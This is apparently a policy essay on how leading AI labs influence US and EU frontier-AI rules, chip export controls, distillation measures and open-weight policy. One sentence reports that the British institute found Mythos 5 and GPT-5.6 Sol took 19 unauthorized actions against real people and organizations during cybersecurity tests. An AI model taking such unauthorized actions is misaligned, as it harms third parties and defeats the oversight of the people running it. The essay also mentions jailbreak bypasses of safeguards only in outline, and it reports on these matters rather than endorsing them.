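The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* has the director of the National Security Agency, rather than AI developers, decide which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers help design only the voluntary framework for sharing models with the government. But Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that officials tell developers where the threshold for coverage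 lies only "as appropriate". A company in regular contact with those officials is therefore more likely to know.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reportedly received a draft of the White House's AI model evaluation framework and submitted joint edits, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. A White House official told Axios that the administration was talking to "many more" companies. Meta and Nvidia were among those at a White House meeting on August 4. The administration had no plans to publish the framework, so companies that were not invited could not read it. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Microsoft among the companies that reviewed it.

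According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an August report, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It leaves out open models and most likely many less advanced ones. Challengers therefore avoid the review, but in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026), some people in the industry say it could still hurt open-source developers if customers come to prefer "government-approved" closed models. That depends on how much buyers care about a review whose terms they can't read.

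Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that the White House did not let even the insider companies scan or photograph the final text. A source described the definition of a frontier model as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". A company would find it hard to tailor a model to a definition that vague.

### What closeness was worth that summer

Working with government testers did not protect Anthropic from government restrictions. In the weeks before it launched Fable 5, the company, the US government, the British institute and private groups spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards. On June 12 the US government still issued an export control order that forced Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 off the market. The order gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*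 (2026). Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a narrow way around Fable's safeguards, and said that other public models could find the same minor software flaws without a bypass.

Two weeks later, White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first request of its kind before a launch. OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's case, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI also said that a staggered release was not its preferred method.

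These events count heavily against the idea that a close relationship with officials leads to lenient treatment. They are weaker evidence on whether it helps a company get out of trouble quickly. The government lifted its controls on Anthropic after about two and a half weeks, and OpenAI announced a full launch for July 9, roughly two weeks after its limited one. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions while CAISI tested GPT-5.6. A small developer might not have been able to spare them. The White House denied that OpenAI had needed or received permission, and no small developer has been through the same process, so there is no case to compare with these two.

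The dispute also led Anthropic into another group that writes standards. After the government lifted the controls, the company said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, quotes the company's hope that the work would become "the basis for systematic rules for the whole industry". A scale that treated narrow jailbreaks as minor would have supported Anthropic's case in June. It could be the right scale, since Anthropic is probably correct that no developer can prevent every narrow jailbreak. But a developer outside the group might have to follow a standard that its competitors built around their own safeguards.

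### Europe's code of practice

The European Union let far more people take part in the drafting. Its AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, and a code of practice, published on July 10, 2025, gives them one way to comply. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the code. Nearly 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and civil society groups, joined when the process opened in September 2024. Model developers also had separate workshops with the experts. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, criticized these workshops as privileged access.

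Even an open process favors organizations that can pay people to attend. Drafting ran for more than nine months in four working groups, and participants had about two weeks to comment on the first draft. Suppose a company needs three specialists to follow all this, at a total cost of $1 million a year. That would be 1% of revenue for a company earning $100 million, but about 0.0015% of Anthropic's reported $65 billion. The smaller company will probably send nobody, so the drafters won't hear which requirements it would find hardest.

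Early drafts of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice included large-scale discrimination among the risks that developers of the most powerful models had to assess. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of risks to consider. The final code requires these developers to assess four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also look for others. If industry pressure caused the change, it was pressure for lighter rules, because a shorter mandatory list reduces the work for every developer the code covers.

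Another provision in the final code may even help newcomers. It requires outside evaluation of the riskiest models but exempts a company that searched early and found no qualified evaluator. A lab that already has an evaluator needs this exemption less than one entering the market.

| Developer | Position in August 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM | Signed in full |
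| Mistral, Cohere, Aleph Alpha | Signed in full |
| xAI | Signed only the chapter on safety and security |
| Meta | Refused to sign |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba | Not among the signatories |

A company that refuses to sign the code of practice must still comply with the AI Act and show its compliance another way. Meta said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the law. Elon Musk's xAI accepted the safety chapter, which places the heaviest duties on frontier developers, but objected strongly to the copyright rules.

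The code's safety chapter requires a developer to write a safety framework, test its models against it and report the results. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already doing much of this, so the code suited them better than it suited a developer starting from nothing. The experts could have copied the best existing practice without any lobbying, so this doesn't prove that the three companies shaped the code. Mistral, Cohere and Aleph Alpha signed it, which suggests that smaller developers did not find it impossible to follow.

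The safety chapter applies only to models that pose a systemic risk, which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so most start-ups can ignore it. Small and medium-sized signatories that train such a model can comply in simpler ways and ask the EU's AI Office for support.

A separate committee, JTC 21, writes technical standards for uses that the AI Act classes as high risk, such as hiring. Once the European Commission has accepted the standards, a company that follows them is legally presumed to comply with the Act. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 committee members in January 2025 and found that 55% represented companies or consultancies, including Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and Google. The count doesn't show whose proposals succeeded, and many of the other companies buy AI instead of developing it, so their interests often differ from Google's.

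### Google's industry-funded regulator

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes giving the industry a permanent seat through a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO), which the industry would fund and a federal agency would supervise. One model for FARO is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, made a similar but stricter proposal on July 14, 2026.

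Both plans rely on industry money, and Hassabis suggested that it come from the leading labs, according to Fortune (2026). Google did not explain how members would divide the cost. If ten members split a hypothetical $200 million budget equally, each would pay $20 million. This is 4% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and about 0.03% for Anthropic. Fees based on revenue would be fairer, but the body would then depend on its largest members for most of its income.

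FARO's board would combine independent directors with industry representatives, but Google did not specify the proportions. Fortune reported that Hassabis wanted the board to include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI, but he did not give proportions either. Neither plan reserves a seat for challengers. A company would join FARO only after developing a frontier model, initially defined as one above 10^26 FLOP. The federal standards institute NIST or FARO would then replace that threshold with a test of capabilities. If FARO wrote the test, its current members would help decide when a challenger had to join, and the challenger would have no vote.

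Before releasing a materially new frontier model, a developer would declare to FARO that it had followed its own published framework and applied appropriate testing standards. Once a year, an outside auditor would check whether this was true, using a predefined set of documents. The developer could respond to criticism and plan corrections before the auditor finalized the report. The procedure's weakness is that the report would go to FARO confidentially, so the public would never see an unfavorable audit. Google already publishes such a framework, so its added costs would be mainly the audit and its share of the budget. The procedure would also be easy on challengers, since they wouldn't have to wait for approval.

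In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes that labs at first voluntarily share models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The rule could apply to open, closed and foreign models, and would exempt those below the frontier. A body that runs these tests could keep a competitor's model off the American market, so the choice of tests is commercially important.

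At least one Google product would benefit from the company's proposals. Google asks Congress to require watermarks "like SynthID", its own system for marking AI-generated content, and Hassabis lists watermarked images among the practices that the tests should encourage. A rival might have to build its own watermark or adopt Google's.

Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, all praised Hassabis's plan, Axios reported. This suggests they don't expect it to favor Google at their expense. Their praise is less reassuring for a challenger, because all three lead companies that would probably be founding members.

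In 1996 the SEC found that dealers had too much influence over the National Association of Securities Dealers, FINRA's predecessor, and that the association had judged some membership applicants by criteria not in its rules. The association agreed to give people from outside the industry at least half the seats on its board. FINRA now also reserves three seats for small firms. The AI proposals could copy both protections.

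The government was interested in the idea. Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on FINRA that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been involved in developing, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy.

### Could regulators manage without the labs?

Regulators would find it very hard to write good tests alone. Only the developer can give them an unreleased model or, if the weights are private, a version without safeguards. They also need people who understand how such models fail, most of whom work at the labs for salaries that governments rarely match. Google proposes that FARO pay market rates with industry money. Excluding the labs would therefore protect competition but make the tests worse, and worse tests could miss a real danger or delay a harmless model.

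Recruits from the labs know where to look for trouble, but they may also find a former employer's methods more natural than a competitor's. Geoffrey Irving, who became the British institute's chief scientist, had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Karpf's worry about evaluators who later apply for jobs at the labs also applies to officials. A waiting period before they could take such a job would reduce the temptation to go easy on a future employer, though it would make recruitment harder.

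The British institute has published findings that could embarrass its partners. In the summer of 2026, it disclosed that two models had taken 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, Nolan reports.

The best protection against coaching is a secret test that no lab helped to write. In the example with 100 requests, both companies would expect to score 90 on such a test and fail. Hassabis proposes "held-out" tests for when the standards body has enough expertise, though labs would advise on the first ones. Only the questions should be secret. A challenger needs to know which models the rule covers, what counts as passing and how to appeal, and the White House framework keeps such matters private. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the rulebook "doesn't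 work" if only technology companies know its contents. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI in public view.

Publishing the changes that companies request would also help. Anyone could then see whether OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had asked for a shorter review, which helps everyone, or for a definition that fits only their own products.

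### Cost check

| | US testing and the June framework | EU code of practice | FARO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Volunteers; the framework includes only closed frontier models | Signatories, with safety duties only for models that pose systemic risk | Developers above 10^26 FLOP at first, later those that meet a capability test |
| What is the added cost? | Staff time and up to 30 days of government access; little for labs that already work with CAISI | Little for labs with safety frameworks; more for a new entrant | Fees, a declaration before each release and a yearly audit |
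| How does it vary with size? | Expert support for testers is easier for a large lab to provide | Following the drafting is mostly a fixed cost, but small firms can comply more simply | Depends on how members divide the budget |
| Who gains if a rival slows or leaves? | Labs that know the tests and thresholds | Labs whose existing methods resemble the code | Members with votes on the standards |

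The American testing system has so far burdened its closest participants most, because the government held up only Anthropic's and OpenAI's releases. The EU code requires little of the leading labs that they did not already do, but it also exempts most small developers from its heaviest duties. FARO would give the leading labs the most lasting advantage, especially if its members wrote the capability test and Congress then adopted Hassabis's rule that a model must pass it before release.

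## Chip export controls, distillation rules and bans on Chinese models

A body like FARO would apply the same test to every developer above its threshold. Chip export controls, bans on Chinese models and most proposals against distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) instead single out competitors by nationality. An American developer that calls for them is openly asking the government to hold back particular rivals. It is less obvious what the developer gives up in return, and whether people with no models to sell want the same rules.

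### What the developers asked for

In early 2025 the White House invited advice on an AI Action Plan, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among those that replied, according to Just Security. DeepSeek had recently released R1, a free model that competed with some of the best American ones.

In its reply, OpenAI (2025) called DeepSeek "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available" and warned that the Chinese Communist Party could force the company to manipulate its models to cause harm. OpenAI proposed sorting countries into three tiers. China and a few countries aligned with it would be in the bottom tier, with no access to American AI. In the top tier, security requirements for data centers "could include" a ban on Chinese equipment and on Chinese models that violate users' privacy and create security risks. OpenAI also wanted governments to coordinate global bans on Huawei's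 chips.

Internet Governance Project (2025), a group that studies internet policy, called these proposals protectionism in "democratic garb". It described them as a ban on Chinese models in every top-tier country, which is somewhat broader than what OpenAI proposed. OpenAI offered the ban as one possible condition for data centers that depend on American technology, and did not say whether every Chinese model would count as a risk. The condition could still apply widely, because OpenAI wanted to put more countries in the top tier and most of their large data centers run on American chips.

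OpenAI's other proposals in the filing would have benefited the company. It wanted AI companies to work with the federal government voluntarily and be shielded from state regulation of frontier models, such as California's vetoed SB 1047, partly because states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than Chinese ones. It also wanted to remove limits on how much computing power each country could buy. Overall, OpenAI asked for restrictions on Chinese competitors and almost nothing that would cost OpenAI money.

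The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic raise alarm over China's Deepseek* compares this filing with Anthropic's. Anthropic focused on biological weapons, reporting that R1 answered most questions about them even when the user's intent was plainly malicious. It asked for tighter chip controls and for government testing of both foreign and American models. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Anthropic was urging still tighter controls because, it said, distillation was helping Chinese labs close the gap quickly.

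In his November 2026 essay on pacing, Amodei wanted the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He also supported three bills.

| Bill | What it would do | Who would pay first |
|---|---|---|
| MATCH Act | Press allied countries to match American limits on selling chipmaking machines to China | The machines' makers, such as ASML in the Netherlands, and Chinese chip factories |
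| AI OVERWATCH Act | Let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can with arms sales | Nvidia and AMD |
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to confirm where exported chips are | Chip companies and their foreign customers |

Chip export controls, distillation rules and bans on Chinese models would not impose a new duty on a company that only trains and sells models. But the speed limit in the same essay would slow Anthropic's research after every major model.

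### How the chip rules work

American companies need a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, to sell advanced chips to China. Until January 2026, BIS presumed it would refuse applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200. It then began judging applications for buyers in China on their merits, provided the seller met certain conditions, but kept the presumption of refusal for Chinese-owned companies elsewhere (BIS, 2026). A Chinese lab might therefore get H200s for a site in Shanghai but would normally be refused them for a site in Malaysia.

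If BIS refuses a license, Nvidia loses a sale and the Chinese lab has to use weaker chips or rent access to better ones. For example, a Singaporean company could buy the chips for a data center in Malaysia and sell the lab access over the internet, without the chips ever entering China.

A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 was meant to stop this. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a seller now needs a license for advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese-owned companies.

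The rule sets the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a score that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H200 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 would reach the limit. That is tiny by current standards, and the economist Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, writes that the rule covers almost any AI data center. Linked sites count together toward the limit. A data center that was already serving Chinese companies above the limit has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license.

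The rule also requires licenses for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts buyers headquartered in the United States, subject to reporting. Microsoft can therefore equip a site in Malaysia without the license that a Malaysian competitor would need. The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage, and two of them, Microsoft and Google, also develop AI models.

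Garcia Herrero expects losses for both the lenders behind Southeast Asia's data centers and the Chinese companies that rent from those centers. Nvidia also loses customers. Before the rule, it had reportedly told cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) reported that after the rule came out, Nvidia told partners in Southeast Asia that it was temporarily suspending shipments.

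### Do American labs get the chips?

When factories can't make enough advanced chips, each one that Nvidia doesn't sell to China can go to another buyer. A 2025 proposal, the GAIN AI Act, would have required chip companies to offer scarce chips to American buyers before selling them to China. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon and Microsoft supported it.

The November rule may have had the same effect. Asian data centers with too few Chinese tenants were trying to sell their capacity to US customers, according to Ronit Jain, quoted in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026). Jain runs Liquid Compute, a startup building an exchange for computing power. By its index, the hourly price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 on November 24. At the lower price, a lab renting 10,000 of them around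 the clock would save about $46 million a year.

The evidence is weak, however. Jain named no buyers or sellers, and he said the price was already falling in October, before BIS announced the rule. The price was also still 58% higher than a year earlier. If the rule did lower prices, every company that rents chips would save money, including challengers. The largest labs might save less because they often buy computing power under long contracts. For Anthropic, $46 million is about 0.07% of its reported annual revenue rate. The leading labs probably gain much more from a slower Chinese competitor than from cheaper chips.

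### How much the controls slow Chinese labs

Epoch AI has the best public figures on the gap in computing power between the US and China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate how much power Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia could use, then estimates which chips filled it. It concludes that the site had the computing capacity of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee. The estimate ranges from 36,000 to 141,000 chips, but even the top figure would be only about 12% of Colossus 2. Epoch found just two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Huawei's.

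Huawei's Ascend 910C is about three-quarters as fast as Nvidia's H100, while Nvidia's B300 is two and a half times as fast as the H100. Huawei also makes far fewer chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's total output of computing power is about a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's.

Both Epoch articles attribute much of this gap to export controls. That is plausible, since the controls restrict chipmaking machines as well as chips, but nobody can observe how well Huawei would have done without them. The comparison of the two sites also omits the chips that Chinese labs rent abroad, so Chinese developers have had more computing power than Huawei's sites suggest. This reliance on rented chips is why the remote-access rule could matter so much to them.

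*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that Moonshot, the Chinese lab behind the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas computing power entirely. Moving from a release every six months to one every year would raise the average age of its newest model from three months to six. If each model were as good relative to its competitors at launch as before, Moonshot would on average fall three months further behind. This would be substantial, given Amodei's view that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

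Another Chinese lab, Z.AI, had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November. The new rule could delay it until early 2027 or later, according to one of the newspaper's sources. In the meantime, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let it match models about three or four times as large. If so, a shortage of chips may be one reason Chinese labs are using them more efficiently. Anonymous sources forecast all these delays within days of the rule taking effect, so the forecasts are much weaker evidence than a count of actual releases would be.

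### Action against distillation

Distilling another company's model, which means training on its outputs, can save a lab much of the work of developing a capability itself. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Distillation is a common technique and isn't illegal in itself. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models, and *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) describes labs using false accounts to get around such barriers.

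Hansen wants Congress to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act and the government to put the labs involved on the Entity List. American companies generally need a license to send controlled technology to anyone on that list. The American Enterprise Institute's *Trump Should Crack Down on Chinese AI Distillation* (2026) also argues that the administration already has several tools.

Anthropic's own proposal, in its June 2026 framework, was milder. Anthropic asked that developers monitor their models for unauthorized distillation and that the government create channels for them to report attacks to an agency and to one another. These measures would add little to Anthropic's costs, because the company already has a commercial reason to stop people copying Claude. Even so, a lab using such safeguards has to find a few false accounts among a very large number of real ones, and it will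 sometimes block a customer who has done nothing wrong.

A badly written distillation law could protect incumbents from American challengers as well as Chinese ones. If Congress prohibited anyone from training a model on a competitor's outputs without permission, instead of targeting fraud or foreign labs, the leading companies' terms of service would have the force of law. Young American developers would then lose a cheap way to improve their models.

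No reliable public estimate exists of how far distillation has narrowed the gap between US and Chinese models. In November, Reuters quoted an unnamed US official who said Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate China's home-grown abilities from those it derives from the United States through means such as distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. They pay particular attention to distillation because its effect is "plausibly significant" and it looks relatively easy to fix.

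The most direct evidence concerns Z.AI's GLM-5.5. One of The Business Times' sources said that better safeguards against distillation had partly caused the model's delay. If that is right, Z.AI had been relying on distilling American models enough for the safeguards to disrupt its plans. But one source's account of one late model can't show whether distillation saved Chinese labs two months or a year.

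### The customers Anthropic turned away

Anthropic also cut off some of its own sales. Its terms already excluded customers in China, but Chinese companies could still buy access through subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025, Anthropic barred any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in excluded countries, including China. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) argued that Chinese law could force Chinese companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services wherever they operated. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) notes that the ban covered these companies' overseas operations, and The Decoder lists ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the companies it could affect.

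TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) described this as the first ban by a major American AI company based on who owns its customers, and reported that it could affect revenue "in the hundreds of millions". A loss of $300 million a year would have been about 4% of the $7 billion in annualized revenue that Amodei gave the following month. Competitors without a similar ban could take the business. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had given up revenue or part of its commercial lead "at many points" to serve its mission.

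The ban also protected Anthropic, which had said it was concerned that Chinese companies would use Claude to advance their own AI through distillation. Stopping ByteDance from learning from Claude could be worth more to Anthropic than ByteDance's payments. But the ban also applies to a Chinese-owned retailer that only wants help with customer service, and turning it away does little to protect Anthropic from competition. The ban is therefore better evidence of sincerity than a policy paper, though we can't fully separate sincerity from self-interest without knowing which customers Anthropic lost.

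### Bans on using Chinese models

American users would bear much of the cost of a ban on Chinese models. Chinese labs publish the weights of many of their best models, so a company can download one and run it on rented chips. Suppose a startup spends $200,000 a year this way, and the same work would cost $1 million through an American lab. A ban would cost the startup an extra $800,000 a year and bring the American lab $1 million in new annual revenue. The startup might find a cheaper American or European open-weight model instead, which would reduce both figures.

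The strength of the security argument depends on how people use the model. DeepSeek's own app sends users' data to a company under Chinese law, so OpenAI's privacy concern is reasonable there. A business that runs downloaded weights on its own servers sends DeepSeek no data. It could still face hidden flaws, such as a model trained to write bad code. This risk would matter greatly in a power station or a defense agency, but much less to a shop that uses the model to write product descriptions.

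The No Adversarial AI Act, a narrower proposal that a bipartisan group in Congress introduced in 2025, would keep federal agencies from using AI made in China and other adversary countries but would not stop private companies. OpenAI's wording could affect many more users because it would apply to data centers that serve private customers. A broad ban would protect OpenAI from cheap competition even where the security benefit was small, so the accusation of protectionism is more convincing here than anywhere else in OpenAI's filing.

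### Protectionism or national security

After Anthropic supported tighter chip controls in 2025, Nvidia told CNBC that America "cannot manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI". Nvidia had a financial interest in opposing the controls, since every refused license could cost it a sale. It also argues that controls encourage China to develop its own chips and leave the market to Huawei. This is a serious long-term objection, but judging by Epoch's figures, Huawei has not come close to replacing Nvidia so far.

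Some American AI developers also objected to the controls. In 2025 Google and Microsoft criticized the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip exports to much of the world. OpenAI wanted to keep the rule's tiers but remove its caps on individual countries. Google and Microsoft sell cloud services abroad, and OpenAI wanted other countries to build on American AI. These complaints concerned sales to friendly countries, so they do not show that the companies wanted Chinese labs to have more chips. The government stopped enforcing the rule in 2025 and formally removed most of it in November 2026.

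U.S. officials started restricting China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT and years before the filings described here, so the leading labs did not invent the policy, although they may have helped to extend it. Many of its current supporters also sell no AI models and do not profit when a Chinese developer such as Moonshot falls behind, though they can still be wrong about the policy. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), Chris McGuire, a senior fellow there, discusses how the United States could keep its advantage after Moonshot released Kimi K3, which he considers probably the best Chinese model. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, argues for action in response to the same release.

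Policy researchers also disagree about how firm the controls will remain. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), Rhodium Group compares robust enforcement with a "transactional" approach to China and considers a path between the two more likely. A lab that planned its business around a permanent barrier to Chinese competition would take a considerable risk.

The controls also matter for the rules that would slow American labs. tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that a slowdown among American companies depends on whether Chinese labs could catch up in the meantime, so weakening distillation would give American companies more room to slow down. In the earlier example of a speed limit, a Chinese lab outside the rule would catch up in two and a half to five years. With fewer chips and no American outputs to learn from, it would need longer. Amodei can therefore consistently argue for both controls on China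 and a speed limit on Anthropic.

But Congress might pass the chip bills and leave out the speed limit. Anthropic would then get the part of its program that restricts it least, and would face weaker Chinese competition without having to slow down itself. It could avoid this by asking legislators to combine the two, at the risk that neither would pass.

### Cost check

| | Chip controls and the remote-access rule | Action against distillation | Bans on Chinese models | Anthropic's customer ban |
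|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Chip companies, data centers and their Chinese-owned customers | Chinese labs; American ones too if the law is broad | Users of Chinese models, and the labs that make them | Anthropic and companies with majority Chinese ownership |
| What is the added cost? | Lost sales for Nvidia and scarcer computing for Chinese labs; almost nothing for American labs | Little for the leaders, which already guard their models | More expensive models for users, and a lost market for Chinese labs | Possibly hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue for Anthropic |
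| How does it vary with size? | Small foreign data centers have fewer other customers to turn to | Heaviest for labs that can't afford to develop the same abilities themselves | Heaviest for startups that depend on cheap models | Grows with the business a company did with Chinese-owned customers |
| Who gains if a rival slows or leaves? | American labs and cloud companies | The labs whose models others copy | Sellers of American models, especially cheap ones | Competitors that still serve the excluded customers, and Anthropic if it prevents copying |

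Apart from the customer ban, these measures mainly bind the proposers' rivals and suppliers. That alone is not enough to condemn chip controls, because the security case for them has substantial support outside the labs. OpenAI's proposal on Chinese models is harder to defend, because it could take a cheap product away from customers who face little of the danger OpenAI describes.

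## Limits on open-weight models

A ban on Chinese models would remove many of the best free models from the market. A rule that never mentions China could have the same effect, and could remove Meta's models too, if it requires something a developer can no longer do after publishing a model's weights. Anthropic's critics suspect it of wanting such rules to protect its paid models from free ones.

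### What developers have proposed

No leading developer is asking for a general ban on publishing weights. Google came close to suggesting a partial one in March 2024, when the US government asked for advice on open models. Its *Response to Request for Comment* (2024) said that some future models might justify "a presumption against the open release of their weights". It also suggested that developers might have to offer their most capable models through an API for an extended period, without a major safety incident, before publishing the weights. An API gives users online access to a model that stays on the developer's computers. Google already sold Gemini this way, so the delay would have affected it little, but a small company that only published weights would have had to build and run an online service first.

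The license Microsoft proposed in 2023 would have gone further, because no developer could have met its terms after publishing a powerful model's weights. OpenAI's 2025 proposal on Chinese models was based on the models' origin.

In a statement of Anthropic's position on July 27, 2026, Amodei wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". The statement followed reports that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Amodei said such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but would not stop criminals, because they are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

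Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accused Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes such models good. This accusation is too broad, because Anthropic's June framework exempts any developer below its compute and financial thresholds. It is more accurate for the most capable open models, because a mandatory test can amount to a ban if an open model has no practical way to pass it.

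### Who signed the July statement

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, set off the dispute. It was free to download and came close to the best American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On July 24, a group of companies responded to talk of a ban with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to give startups and researchers more computing power. They also defended distillation as a normal technique, while accepting targeted action against unlawful copying.

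More than 270 companies and organizations had signed the letter by August 3, including Nvidia, Meta, Amazon, Mistral, Cohere and SpaceX, which owns xAI. OpenAI and Google did not sign at first but joined within days, after coverage had focused on their absence, as Masnick noted. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described Anthropic as the only frontier lab that declined to sign. The main Chinese labs are not on the list either, though the letter was about American policy.

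| Developer | What it does with its weights | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Keeps them all private | Did not sign; wants the same mandatory tests for open and closed models |
| OpenAI | Keeps its flagship models private; has published some smaller language models since August 2025 | Signed; wants federal rules for the frontier only |
| Google | Keeps Gemini private; publishes the lightweight Gemma models | Signed; Hassabis wants one test for open and closed frontier models |
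| Meta | Built its reputation on the open Llama models; more selective since 2025 | Signed; rejects review before release |
| Mistral | Publishes some models and sells access to others | Signed |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba | Publish many of their models | Not among the signatories |

Meta's position has changed the most. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047 largely on the grounds that the bill threatened its freedom to publish its models. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it open sourced. By August 2026 it was again publishing the weights of some models.

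The signatories had commercial reasons too. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and that Replit, a coding platform that signed, builds its product on other companies' models. OpenAI may have feared government control over which models a company can offer.

Google and OpenAI gave up almost nothing by signing the letter. Both keep their best models private and release the weights of smaller ones, which most frontier rules would exempt. They could therefore praise open weights and still support tests that would mainly burden companies that release the weights of models near the frontier. Microsoft hosts the letter despite the license it proposed in 2023. OpenAI did at least address the conflict in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), warning that frontier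 safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name".

### Duties that depend on control

A rule can apply equally to every developer and still require something that only developers of closed models can do. The difficulty usually begins when a developer publishes a model's weights and loses control of the copies.

| Duty | Developer that keeps its weights private | Developer that publishes its weights |
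|---|---|---|
| Test the model before release | Can comply | Can comply, but should also test modified versions |
| Keep the weights secure | Can comply | Only until release |
| Monitor use | Can comply on its own service | Only for copies it runs itself |
| Cut off a user | Can close an account, though the user may open another | Cannot, once the user has a copy |
| Prevent modification | Can refuse or supervise fine-tuning | Can forbid it in a license but not prevent it |
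| Fix a flaw after release | Can update the model for everyone | Can publish a better version, but users may keep the old one |
| Withdraw the model | Can switch it off | Can remove its own download page, but not other people's copies |

An open-weight developer can test a model as well as any other developer, but it has more to test. OpenAI (2024) told the government that the tests should cover a reasonable range of changes that a malicious user might make. It expected an assessment to add at most a small fraction to the cost of a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars. For a cheap model, the added cost could be proportionally large enough to discourage small developers, so OpenAI would have exempted those models.

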